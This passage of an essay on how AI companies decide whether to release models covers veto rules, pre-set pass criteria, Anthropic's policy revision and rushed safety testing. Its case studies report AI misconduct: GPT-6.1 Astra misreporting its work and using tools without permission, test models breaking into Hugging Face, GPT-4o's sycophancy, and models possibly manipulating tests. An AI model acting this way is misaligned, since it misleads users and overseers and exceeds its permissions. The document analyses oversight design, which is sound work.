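If one objection is enough to stop a release, a bad release gets through only when all five reviewers miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so this rule stops about 99% of bad releases. But the chance that all five accept a good release is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the rule also stops about 41% of good ones.

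For a majority rule, the calculation adds up the chances of exactly three, four and five objections. For a bad release, these are about 35%, 26% and 8%, which total 68% before rounding. For a good release, they total less than 1%. The last two columns of the table assume that 100 in every 1,000 proposed releases are bad.

| Objections needed | Bad releases stopped | Good releases stopped | Bad ones that get through, out of 100 | Good ones stopped, out of 900 |
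|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% | 1 | 369 |
| Two | 91% | 8% | 9 | 73 |
| Three | 68% | 0.9% | 32 | 8 |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to release a bad model than to stop a good one. A company that lowers the requirement from three objections to two stops 23 more bad releases and 66 more good ones. The change is worthwhile if a bad release does more than about 2.8 times as much damage as a needless stop. Going from two objections to one stops only 8 more bad releases and another 295 good ones, so a bad release would have to do more than about 38 times as much damage. If bad releases are rarer, at 10 in every 1,000, the two thresholds rise to about 31 and 423 times.

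A company could reasonably use different rules for different kinds of release. An update that makes a hosted chatbot more irritating is probably less than three times as bad as a needless delay, so a majority vote is enough. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might be thousands of times as bad, so it makes sense to let any one member veto the release, even if nearly all such releases are harmless.

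The ratio also depends on what a veto does. A mistaken veto that cancels the model wastes months of work, while one that holds the model for ten working days so that someone can investigate the objection costs two weeks of sales. Companies that worry about giving people vetoes can therefore shorten the hold instead of making vetoes harder to use.

### When reviewers are not independent

The 99% figure assumes that five reviewers judge independently, which colleagues rarely do. They read the same test report, talk to each other and notice what the chief executive hopes to hear. In the extreme case, four reviewers copy the fifth, so the company in effect has one reviewer and stops 60% of bad releases and 10% of good ones, whichever rule it uses.

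If the reviewers copy one another half the time and judge separately otherwise, a single veto stops 79% of bad releases. About 21 in 100 get through, up from about 1 in 100 when the reviewers always judge separately. The majority rule drops much less, from 68% to 64%, because it relies less on one reviewer noticing what the rest missed. A company gains very little by adding five more people who have read the same report. It would do better to add one person who has seen different evidence or reports to a different boss.

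Uneven expertise causes a different problem. Suppose a model is dangerous only because of what it can do in biology, and only one of the five reviewers knows enough biology to notice. That reviewer objects with probability 0.6, while the other four see nothing wrong and object with probability 0.1, as they would to a good release. Majority rule stops about 3% of these dangerous models. Letting any reviewer veto a release stops 74%, partly because the other reviewers sometimes object for mistaken reasons. If only the biologist has a veto, the company stops 60% of these models and 10% of good ones. This is a strong argument for giving experts vetoes in their own subjects rather than having a mixed committee vote.

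People may also behave differently once they hold a veto. A reviewer who would readily object when it takes three objections to stop a launch may hesitate when one is enough, especially if two hundred colleagues have worked on the model. If the chance that each reviewer objects to a bad release falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a single veto stops 83% of bad releases. That is still more than majority rule stops when the chance stays at 0.6, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

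### Whether insiders have the right to decide

The arithmetic covers only how well reviewers detect bad releases. But most of the people who would suffer from a disaster don't work at the company, so there is also the question of who is entitled to take that risk on their behalf.

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams that worked on keeping advanced AI under control, and then wrote *Principles for the AGI Race*. Its first principle is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow when making a risky decision. That could mean informing legislators, involving people in other countries and finding out what the public thinks. At the very least, it means including people without a conflict of interest, so that those with a great deal of money or power at stake don't decide alone.

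Saunders also counts a non-financial conflict of interest, which is that people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. By this standard, a safety team cannot be the neutral party, however sincere its members are.

A related principle is to avoid giving power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable. Saunders's example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein helped start it by warning President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible. Szilárd later organised a petition asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. By then the scientists had no say in how others would use their work.

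Under the other six principles, companies should not impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Companies that justify a risk by saying they are in a race should decide in advance when they would stop racing, find out how close their rivals really are, weigh how bad a rival's victory would be and seriously try the alternatives. People who notice that they can no longer keep to their principles should usually leave, as Saunders did.

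Sharing authority widely has its own problems. Each person added to the decision tends to know less about the model, and a company that tries to answer to everyone may choose whatever is easiest to explain. People with no stake in a release lose nothing by delaying it needlessly, so they may object more often to good releases. Saunders accepts that consulting more people eventually takes too much time or reveals too much. But a company that cites secrecy should be able to describe a specific threat, and it can often consult people early about hypothetical cases. For example, outside advisers could spend a month in spring considering what to do with a model that finds flaws in banking software. If the company had such a model in autumn and only a week to decide, it would already have their answer.

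A small group of well-informed outsiders seems the best compromise. OpenAI's board committee is an attempt at one, but its independence has limits. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who had recently joined both boards run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

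### The three questions of *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

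The question about insiders concerns the power to stop something, not just to recommend a delay or publish a concern. The question about outsiders matters because at most companies, outside evaluators can warn and publish but cannot prevent a release. The last question is about time, because a veto is of little use to someone who is still studying one model when the company starts training its successor.

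Rosenbacke and colleagues set a test for each answer because a company could easily respond with reassuring prose. To pass, an answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never used or tested its power can still pass if it says so.

OpenAI's answer about insiders would be partly satisfactory, because the public can easily identify the chief executive but not a person the chief executive designates. There is also a count of formal requests for delay, though the public learned it from the Musk trial and not from a company report. Kolter testified that the board committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. Anthropic's policy gives a date and lists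 two posts, one of which the public can easily match to a person. It does not give the number of releases that either post-holder has stopped.

A company could publish the information the test requires within a week, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. It is less certain that publishing it would improve any decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they cite do not establish that their measures will work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

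### Delay, politics and scapegoats

Managers have good reasons to be wary of vetoes. Someone who can stop a launch can also demand a bigger budget in return for consent, delay a rival team, or keep raising small concerns until the opportunity has passed. Colleagues may respond by calling a new model an update to avoid needing approval.

OpenAI's rule against filibustering addresses a real danger, because an advisory group that had to report before every launch could block one by never finishing its report. But the rule is broader than it needs to be, since it lets leadership proceed without the group at any time, even when the group is working quickly. A deadline would solve the same problem by letting the decision go ahead without the group's advice only if the group has not reported within ten working days of receiving the final results. Similar limits can discourage people from using a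 veto as a bargaining chip. The person who stops a release gives a written reason, the hold expires unless someone renews it, and the owner can appeal to the board within days.

The little evidence available suggests that a committee can have the power to stop a release without constant conflict. Kolter told the court that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. That could mean OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays were short and caused the company little trouble. Kolter also described the committee as requesting delays rather than ordering them, so the public doesn't know what would happen if a chief executive refused.

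Naming one owner creates a different risk, that colleagues will blame that person for a failure many of them caused. A chief executive could press a middle manager to approve a release, put nothing in writing, and later fault the manager's judgement. Fear of blame can also make an owner too cautious, since the public notices harmful releases but rarely hears about useful models that were never released. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing to operate on the sickest patients.

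They propose judging owners by how they made the decision, not by how it turned out. A review after an accident would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, admitted what was uncertain and answered warnings in writing. An owner who did all this would have a defence, but one who ignored a warning without giving a reason would not. They concede that this only reduces the problem, because complex failures don't always trace back to one person or decision.

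It also helps to choose an owner who can realistically refuse a launch. If nobody below the chief executive could do so, then the chief executive is the real owner, and the record should name them. Naming someone junior instead would make the scapegoat problem worse, and the chief executive would still make the decision.

### Signs that authority exists only on paper

A company can set up a safety committee, publish its terms of reference and hold meetings every month without the committee ever affecting a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's 1977 theory that organisations often adopt formal structures because these make them look legitimate, while the daily work goes on separately.

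A veto that nobody has ever used or tested is a warning sign. Every release may have been good, but the people with vetoes may also have been afraid to use them or unaware that they had them. The company can find out by running a drill in which it puts an imaginary model with an obvious fault through the process and sees whether anyone stops the launch. Frequent vetoes don't prove that the process works either, since they may mean that staff keep proposing bad releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them, before anyone had to use a veto. They also cite the Swiss financial regulator as a warning. It had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

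Another sign is that the person deciding can dismiss advisers who oppose a release. Saunders feared that OpenAI could fire a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and use a legal agreement to silence them. OpenAI has since taken steps to undo those agreements, but the 2025 framework still lets leadership choose the group's members every year. A company can also disband the team that supports its advisers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A company could protect its advisers by requiring the board's consent to remove them. Anthropic's policy sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to at least one board member, but its governance rules do not state who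 can remove the officer.

The authority to stop a release is also weak when people disagree about whether the release needs review at all. Murati testified that Altman and Kwon disagreed about this over GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's 2025 framework is an improvement because the Safety Advisory Group now decides when it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, so a second-hand legal opinion should no longer settle the matter. Some uncertainty remains at board level, because the board's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve "safety and security" matters, but OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions that includes.

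Overseers can also have plenty of formal power but too little help to use it. OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support their oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The committee could have halted the models' release, but the break-in happened during testing, before any release, and it is unclear whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

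## Setting the criteria before the test results arrive

People who hold a veto still need to know when to use it. On the hypothetical Tuesday call, the group had set no limit on how many requests for malicious software the model could fulfill, and everyone knew that judging the 11 failures acceptable would keep the launch on schedule.

Such a call can go wrong even if everyone on it is honest. One person might argue that real criminals wouldn't reword their requests so carefully. Another might point out that textbooks contain much of the same code, and a third that filters in the finished product will catch most of these requests. All of this may be true. But if the model had complied with only 2 requests, nobody would have asked whether 2 was misleadingly low. People check unwelcome results much more carefully than welcome ones, so their mistakes tend to favour the launch. Medical researchers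 guard against a similar habit by registering which outcome will count as success before they begin a drug trial.

If a group set a limit of 4 one month earlier, it can still make these arguments, but it has to use them to argue for an exception, and somebody has to sign that exception.

Early criteria also give staff time to meet them. Anthropic says it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because its safety framework required stronger safeguards for more capable models. It turned the filters on in May 2025. Anthropic is praising its own policy, but the account is plausible, since work that needs many departments rarely gets done without a requirement and a deadline.

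### Thresholds, safety cases and comparisons with the last model

Thresholds are the most familiar kind of criterion. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, contains one for cyberattacks. A model crosses this threshold when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must protect the weights against most would-be thieves. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, but the rule is specific enough for a reader to tell what would break it.

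Thresholds work worst when a model is close to one. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. The models had enough biology knowledge to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

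A threshold therefore needs a rule for when the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it. In that situation, Anthropic chose to apply the stricter safeguards. OpenAI also acted before it was certain in August 2026. One of its two reasons for concern was "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. A company that writes this default into its criteria ("if we can't rule it out, we treat the model as having crossed the threshold") won't have to argue about it a week before launch.

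Some thresholds are hard even to define. Anthropic has one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it defined this as fitting two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools sped up research dramatically but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

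A safety case requires the company to argue, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any large run of reinforcement learning continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

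A safety case is flexible enough to cover an unforeseen danger, but its writers can also use that flexibility to defend a decision they have already made. They choose the evidence, and they usually want the case to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company that relies on safety cases still has to decide some things beforehand, especially what evidence would defeat the case and who has the authority to reject it.

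The simplest criterion is that a new model must be no worse than the last one. METR's template includes a version of this to reduce paperwork, letting a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one skip some of the repeat assessments. The comparison takes little work because the old scores already exist. But it is only adequate if the last model was safe enough, and it doesn't cover abilities that the last model didn't have.

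It also allows standards to slip gradually. Suppose the old model disobeys its instructions in 10 of 200 test tasks and the new one in 20. The new model passes, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the usual statistical test sets the limit at 5%. If the next model disobeys in 33 tasks, it passes too, because the increase from 20 also falls just short of significance. The failure rate has then more than tripled in two releases without any release breaking the rule. Comparing every model with a fixed reference, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the gradual increase.

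### From a vague criterion to a usable one

Many companies would willingly adopt the rule that "the model must reliably stay within what users have authorised", but nobody could use it to stop a launch, because each person at the meeting can decide what "reliably" means. The table gives an invented version that would work better.

| Part | Usable version |
|---|---|
| Measure | The model attempts 400 tasks. In each, it could finish faster by using a file, account or tool that the user has not allowed. Testers who did not train the model count how often it does so. |
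| Conditions | The testers use the version that customers will get, with the same tools. They run the test once, on tasks that the training team has not seen. |
| Pass mark | The model oversteps in no more than 4 of the 400 tasks. |
| Response | At 5 or more, there is no general release. The company may retrain the model and test it on new tasks. |
| Waiver | Only the board's safety committee may grant one, in writing, for named customers and for at most 30 days. |

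Chance still affects the result with 400 tasks. A model that oversteps in 0.5% of such tasks passes about 95% of the time, compared with about 28% for one that oversteps in 1.5% and about 10% for one that oversteps in 2%. This is a reasonable filter if the testers run it once. If they can repeat it on fresh tasks until the model passes, with three attempts in total, the 1.5% model's chance of passing rises from 28% to 63% without any improvement in the model. A team could get much the same effect by retraining the model slightly after each failure, so the decision owner should see every failed run as well as the final pass.

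The pass mark needs a reason. If customers will give the model a million tasks a day that contain this sort of temptation, a rate of 1% means 10,000 unauthorised actions a day. That might be tolerable if the typical overstep is opening the wrong folder, but not if it is sending money. Scores from people and earlier models can also help in choosing the mark. Another template from METR leaves the pass marks blank but prints reference scores beside them. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, for example, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1%. The template sets its early-warning marks well below both scores, and a model that reaches any of these marks no longer counts as clearly harmless.

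Even a precise criterion can be falsely reassuring. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model could then behave well for 400 tasks and differently afterwards. The company can also set pass marks only for faults that someone has thought to measure.

### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, praising users' ideas and endorsing their feelings far too readily.

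OpenAI published its own review of the episode that May. The update had scored well on the company's standard tests, and a trial with a small share of users also looked good. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good results. It released the update and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

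The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in the trial had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily with the new version, and that staff who worked on the model's behaviour had found it too flattering before the launch. OpenAI has an interest in describing the mistake as a gap in its testing, and the newspaper relied partly on employees who may have wanted to show that they were right. But in both accounts, people inside the company noticed the problem and the launch went ahead.

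The trial was a poor safeguard against flattery. By Chen's account, training on users' approval had helped cause the problem, and OpenAI then checked the result partly by looking at whether users liked it. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that the company doesn't try to maximise the time people spend on ChatGPT, but does care whether they are still coming back three months later. It takes their return as a sign of value, although people also return to those who flatter them.

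OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no measure of it, no pass mark and no planned response to a failure. After the episode, it promised to treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good.

A company can also decide in advance how to respond to testers' unease, without claiming to measure it. For example, it might decide that if two of its five expert testers independently report the same worry, it will delay the launch until somebody has built a test for it. Testers could then delay a launch without having to prove they were right, and managers wouldn't have to decide how seriously to take the worry with a launch date approaching.

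### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

Seventeen months later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose faults had appeared in testing. It was due to launch in October 2026 in ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says the model deceived testers more than its predecessors had. It misreported what it had and hadn't done to complete a task, and used outside tools and services without asking permission.

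Earlier models sometimes gave up too soon, which OpenAI calls laziness. CBS News quotes Jain as saying that Astra did better. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the company had to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour. The two are probably linked, because a more persistent model has more chances to try something it shouldn't.

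OpenAI abandoned this version even though the timing gave it reasons to launch. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that the announcement came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model. OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions and planned to investigate the cause of the faults.

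Jain said that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". It is unclear whether OpenAI had written that bar down before the results came in.

Some evidence suggests that it had. Asianet Newsable wrote that the model fell short of the company's "deployment thresholds", though this may be the outlet's own phrase. In November, OpenAI said that it holds back models such as Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that it had strengthened its requirements since the Hugging Face break-in in July. The reports also compare Astra with earlier models, so OpenAI may have had a rule that a new model must score no worse than earlier ones.

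Other evidence suggests that OpenAI made the judgement after seeing the results. It has not published a figure that Astra missed. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which sounds more like people weighing results than checking them against a limit. OpenAI published its early guidelines for safety cases in training on the day of the announcement, and it was still working on a framework to codify those practices. The bar probably did not come from the company's main public framework, which is designed for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that misdescribes its work to a user is usually a much smaller problem.

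The decision also came at an unusual time. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to restrict the company, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Launching a model known to exceed its permissions would have looked reckless that week, whether or not a written rule forbade it. OpenAI may well have had a firm criterion and kept to it, but outsiders will learn more from what it does with a similar model when it is under less pressure.

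The company clearly had better evidence than in April 2025, when the people worried about GPT-4o had only an impression. This time, the people worried about Astra had test results about the fault itself. An unwritten bar can stop a bad release if someone has measured the right thing, but the company can lower it next time. Nobody outside, and perhaps few people inside, would be able to tell.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

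A written rule is easier to check, but the company that wrote it can usually change it. The best-known example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, promoted promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards must be in place. The hope was to prepare for risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had this structure. The company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. By GovAI's count, eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

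Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it turned many of the stricter safeguards planned for future models, such as security good enough to stop governments from stealing the weights, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. In return, the company began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

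The old rules were becoming difficult to apply. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which meant being able to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it published a report on the risk of harmful goals even though its finding didn't require one. The new policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

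Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, thinks triggers with severe consequences distort the judgement of the people who apply them. If the company had declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, its own policy might have forced it to stop work for a long time. Staff therefore felt strong pressure to find that the model was under the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. Karnofsky doesn't believe they made any unreasonable calls, but expects them to write more honest risk reports when a frank answer no longer brings a penalty.

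Karnofsky's other main argument is that a company achieves little by pausing alone. Its rivals would carry on, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. Governments might not take the pause as a warning, because a company can lose the ability to show that a model is safe long before it can convince others that it is dangerous. Some of the safeguards may also be unattainable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Karnofsky found that staff worked hard towards ambitious goals they could reach, such as the filters for weapons requests, but that distant goals produced little except anxiety about how to avoid them.

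Critics of the change reply that a company has committed itself to nothing if it can rewrite the rule when the rule begins to hurt the company. The old policy described in detail when Anthropic would pause, but they argue that in practice a pause depended on an unwritten condition, that the company's leaders still thought pausing was a good idea. Some of them remember Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding, and believe that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

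The argument about temptation is persuasive, but it also supports solutions other than Anthropic's. If people can't fairly judge a threshold that would hurt their own company, someone else could judge it. Anthropic instead removed the painful consequence, which makes it easier to answer honestly but leaves much less depending on the answer.

The argument about pausing alone is harder to dismiss, though OpenAI's experience later in 2026 complicates it. OpenAI paused some training and gave up a launch while its rivals carried on. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company acknowledged a competitive disadvantage. A leading company can evidently slow down by itself for a while, but it is less clear that a rule written in advance caused OpenAI to do so. The Critical threshold and the Hugging Face break-in both seem to have played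 some part in August.

GovAI criticises the change but ends up mildly in favour of it. It compares three things Anthropic could have done. The company could have honoured the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise but used an existing escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why. GovAI prefers the third option because it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't follow.

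GovAI still expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends the release would attract less attention than a broken promise or an actual pause. GovAI also worries that other companies will cite Anthropic as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. It argues that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every release above a certain level of capability.

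The value of the old promise depends largely on whether Anthropic would have kept it. GovAI had already thought this unlikely, so it considered the loss of the promise less serious. Anyone who had relied on the promise lost more, including employees who might have accepted a risky project because they trusted the company to stop in time.

### Clauses that relax safeguards when rivals do

Anthropic's old promise always allowed exceptions. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. The second version, in 2024, had a much broader exception. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would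 also press the US government to act.

OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. According to The Decoder, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has promised to first confirm that the risk has changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

These clauses rest on marginal risk. A company that withholds a model when criminals can get the same help elsewhere protects hardly anyone, and may lose influence to a competitor that cares less about safety. This can be a good argument in a single case.

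Judging a model by its marginal risk works badly when every company does it. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help the same criminal. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because four others would remain. Every model's marginal risk is zero, but the criminal still gets help that would have been unavailable if all five companies had held back. The clauses can also lower standards step by step, since they allow the other companies to follow the one with the weakest safeguards.

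The comparison is also hard to check. A company knows its own safeguards in detail but has to guess at its rivals', especially for models the rivals use only internally. A chief executive who wants to launch will find it easy to believe that a competitor is about to launch something worse.

Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Under its current policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match them or delay until it can. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether either condition holds. The promises are therefore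 weakest in a close race between secretive companies, when the pressure to skimp on safety is also greatest.

Shared thresholds would address the problem more directly. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers should have to show adequate safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability levels, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Like any voluntary agreement, the plan would let a company that declines to join gain from everyone else's caution. But if it worked, no company could justify a release by pointing to a rival's lower standards.

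### Making a rule harder to bend

A company can keep the right to change its criteria and still make it difficult to change them for a bad reason.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect. Outsiders can see what changed but may have no chance to object first. A company could instead promise 60 days' notice before it loosens a criterion, while letting stricter ones apply at once. It could also judge each model by the criteria in force when testing began. Managers then couldn't get a failing model through by loosening the criteria, although they could still loosen them for the next model.

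Approval by a different body helps most if that body doesn't share the managers' incentives. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, which is a check, but the Trust is only consulted. Requiring the Trust's consent for any change that weakens a safeguard would be a stronger check. The Trust, or an expert it appoints, could also decide whether a model has crossed an ambiguous threshold. That would address Karnofsky's point about temptation without removing the consequences of crossing one. It would be slower, and outsiders might be too ready to find that a threshold had been crossed, so they would need a deadline and access to the people who ran the tests.

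Companies should also publish their waivers. A useful notice would include the model, the criterion, the result, the company's reason for going ahead, and the date the waiver expires. Anthropic already reports notable departures from the safeguards it has described, but generally in its next risk report, which may be months away. It would be better to publish within two weeks, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

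A disclosure Anthropic made in October 2024 suggests what such notices might look like. It listed several ways in which the company had fallen short of its own policy during the policy's first year. For instance, Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Because Anthropic published both the lapses and the change, outsiders can debate whether it learned something about testing or loosened a standard it had failed to meet.

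Companies that publish their waivers might be tempted to write criteria so lax that they never need one. To guard against this, a board can check once a year which criteria any model has failed or nearly failed, and tighten the rest. Waivers also partly address Karnofsky's objection to rigid rules. If a criterion turns out to be wrong for one model, the company can waive it for that model, explain why, and keep it in force for the next.

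## Giving the review enough time

Setting a pass mark a month ahead does little good if the test results arrive on the morning of the launch. Reviewers still have to read the results, investigate failures and rerun any test that looks odd. If the launch date is fixed, each of these tasks would delay the launch, and reviewers end up looking only for problems serious enough to stop it.

### A week to test GPT-4o

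OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o. Three people told The Washington Post for a July story that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, which took one week. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

A member of the team that ran the tests replied that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could start as soon as they had the model. In April, it had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners, had held back some features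 for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

Staff had expected the model to pass, and no evidence has emerged that it should have failed. The fallback was also a good idea, because it made refusing the new version much easier. OpenAI could still have kept its launch date and held its party. But the fallback could help only if somebody found and understood a problem within days. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. When a model arrives late and the launch date doesn't move, reviewers usually lose the time to think about the results.

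### From months to days

After OpenAI promised more time, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, notes that the reporting relied on eight people familiar with the work. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a much more capable model.

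Two of the newspaper's other complaints were about which models were tested. OpenAI sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an unfinished version of a model. It had also promised to check whether extra training could bring out dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, but had reportedly done this only with older and weaker models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published four days after the story, promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks.

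The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the decline, since OpenAI was still adjusting that model during the six months and had fewer ready-made tests. A computer can also run ten thousand test questions overnight, but automation doesn't help a biologist who needs three days to work out whether a model's advice would succeed in a laboratory, or a manager who has to decide what an ambiguous result means. It would be more useful to know how long the slowest important test takes and whether OpenAI waited for it.

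OpenAI changed its approach in 2026, after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. By November it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved to outside customers. The company says its new requirements slow releases. But it does not appear to have published a minimum number of days for any review, so outsiders can't tell whether a review as short as the one in May 2024 would break its rules.

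### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-documented case of a technical warning conflicting with a launch date is that of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA planned to launch it on the morning of 28 January 1986, after several postponements and an attempt it had called off the day before. Forecasters expected a freezing night, which worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and they sealed more slowly when cold.

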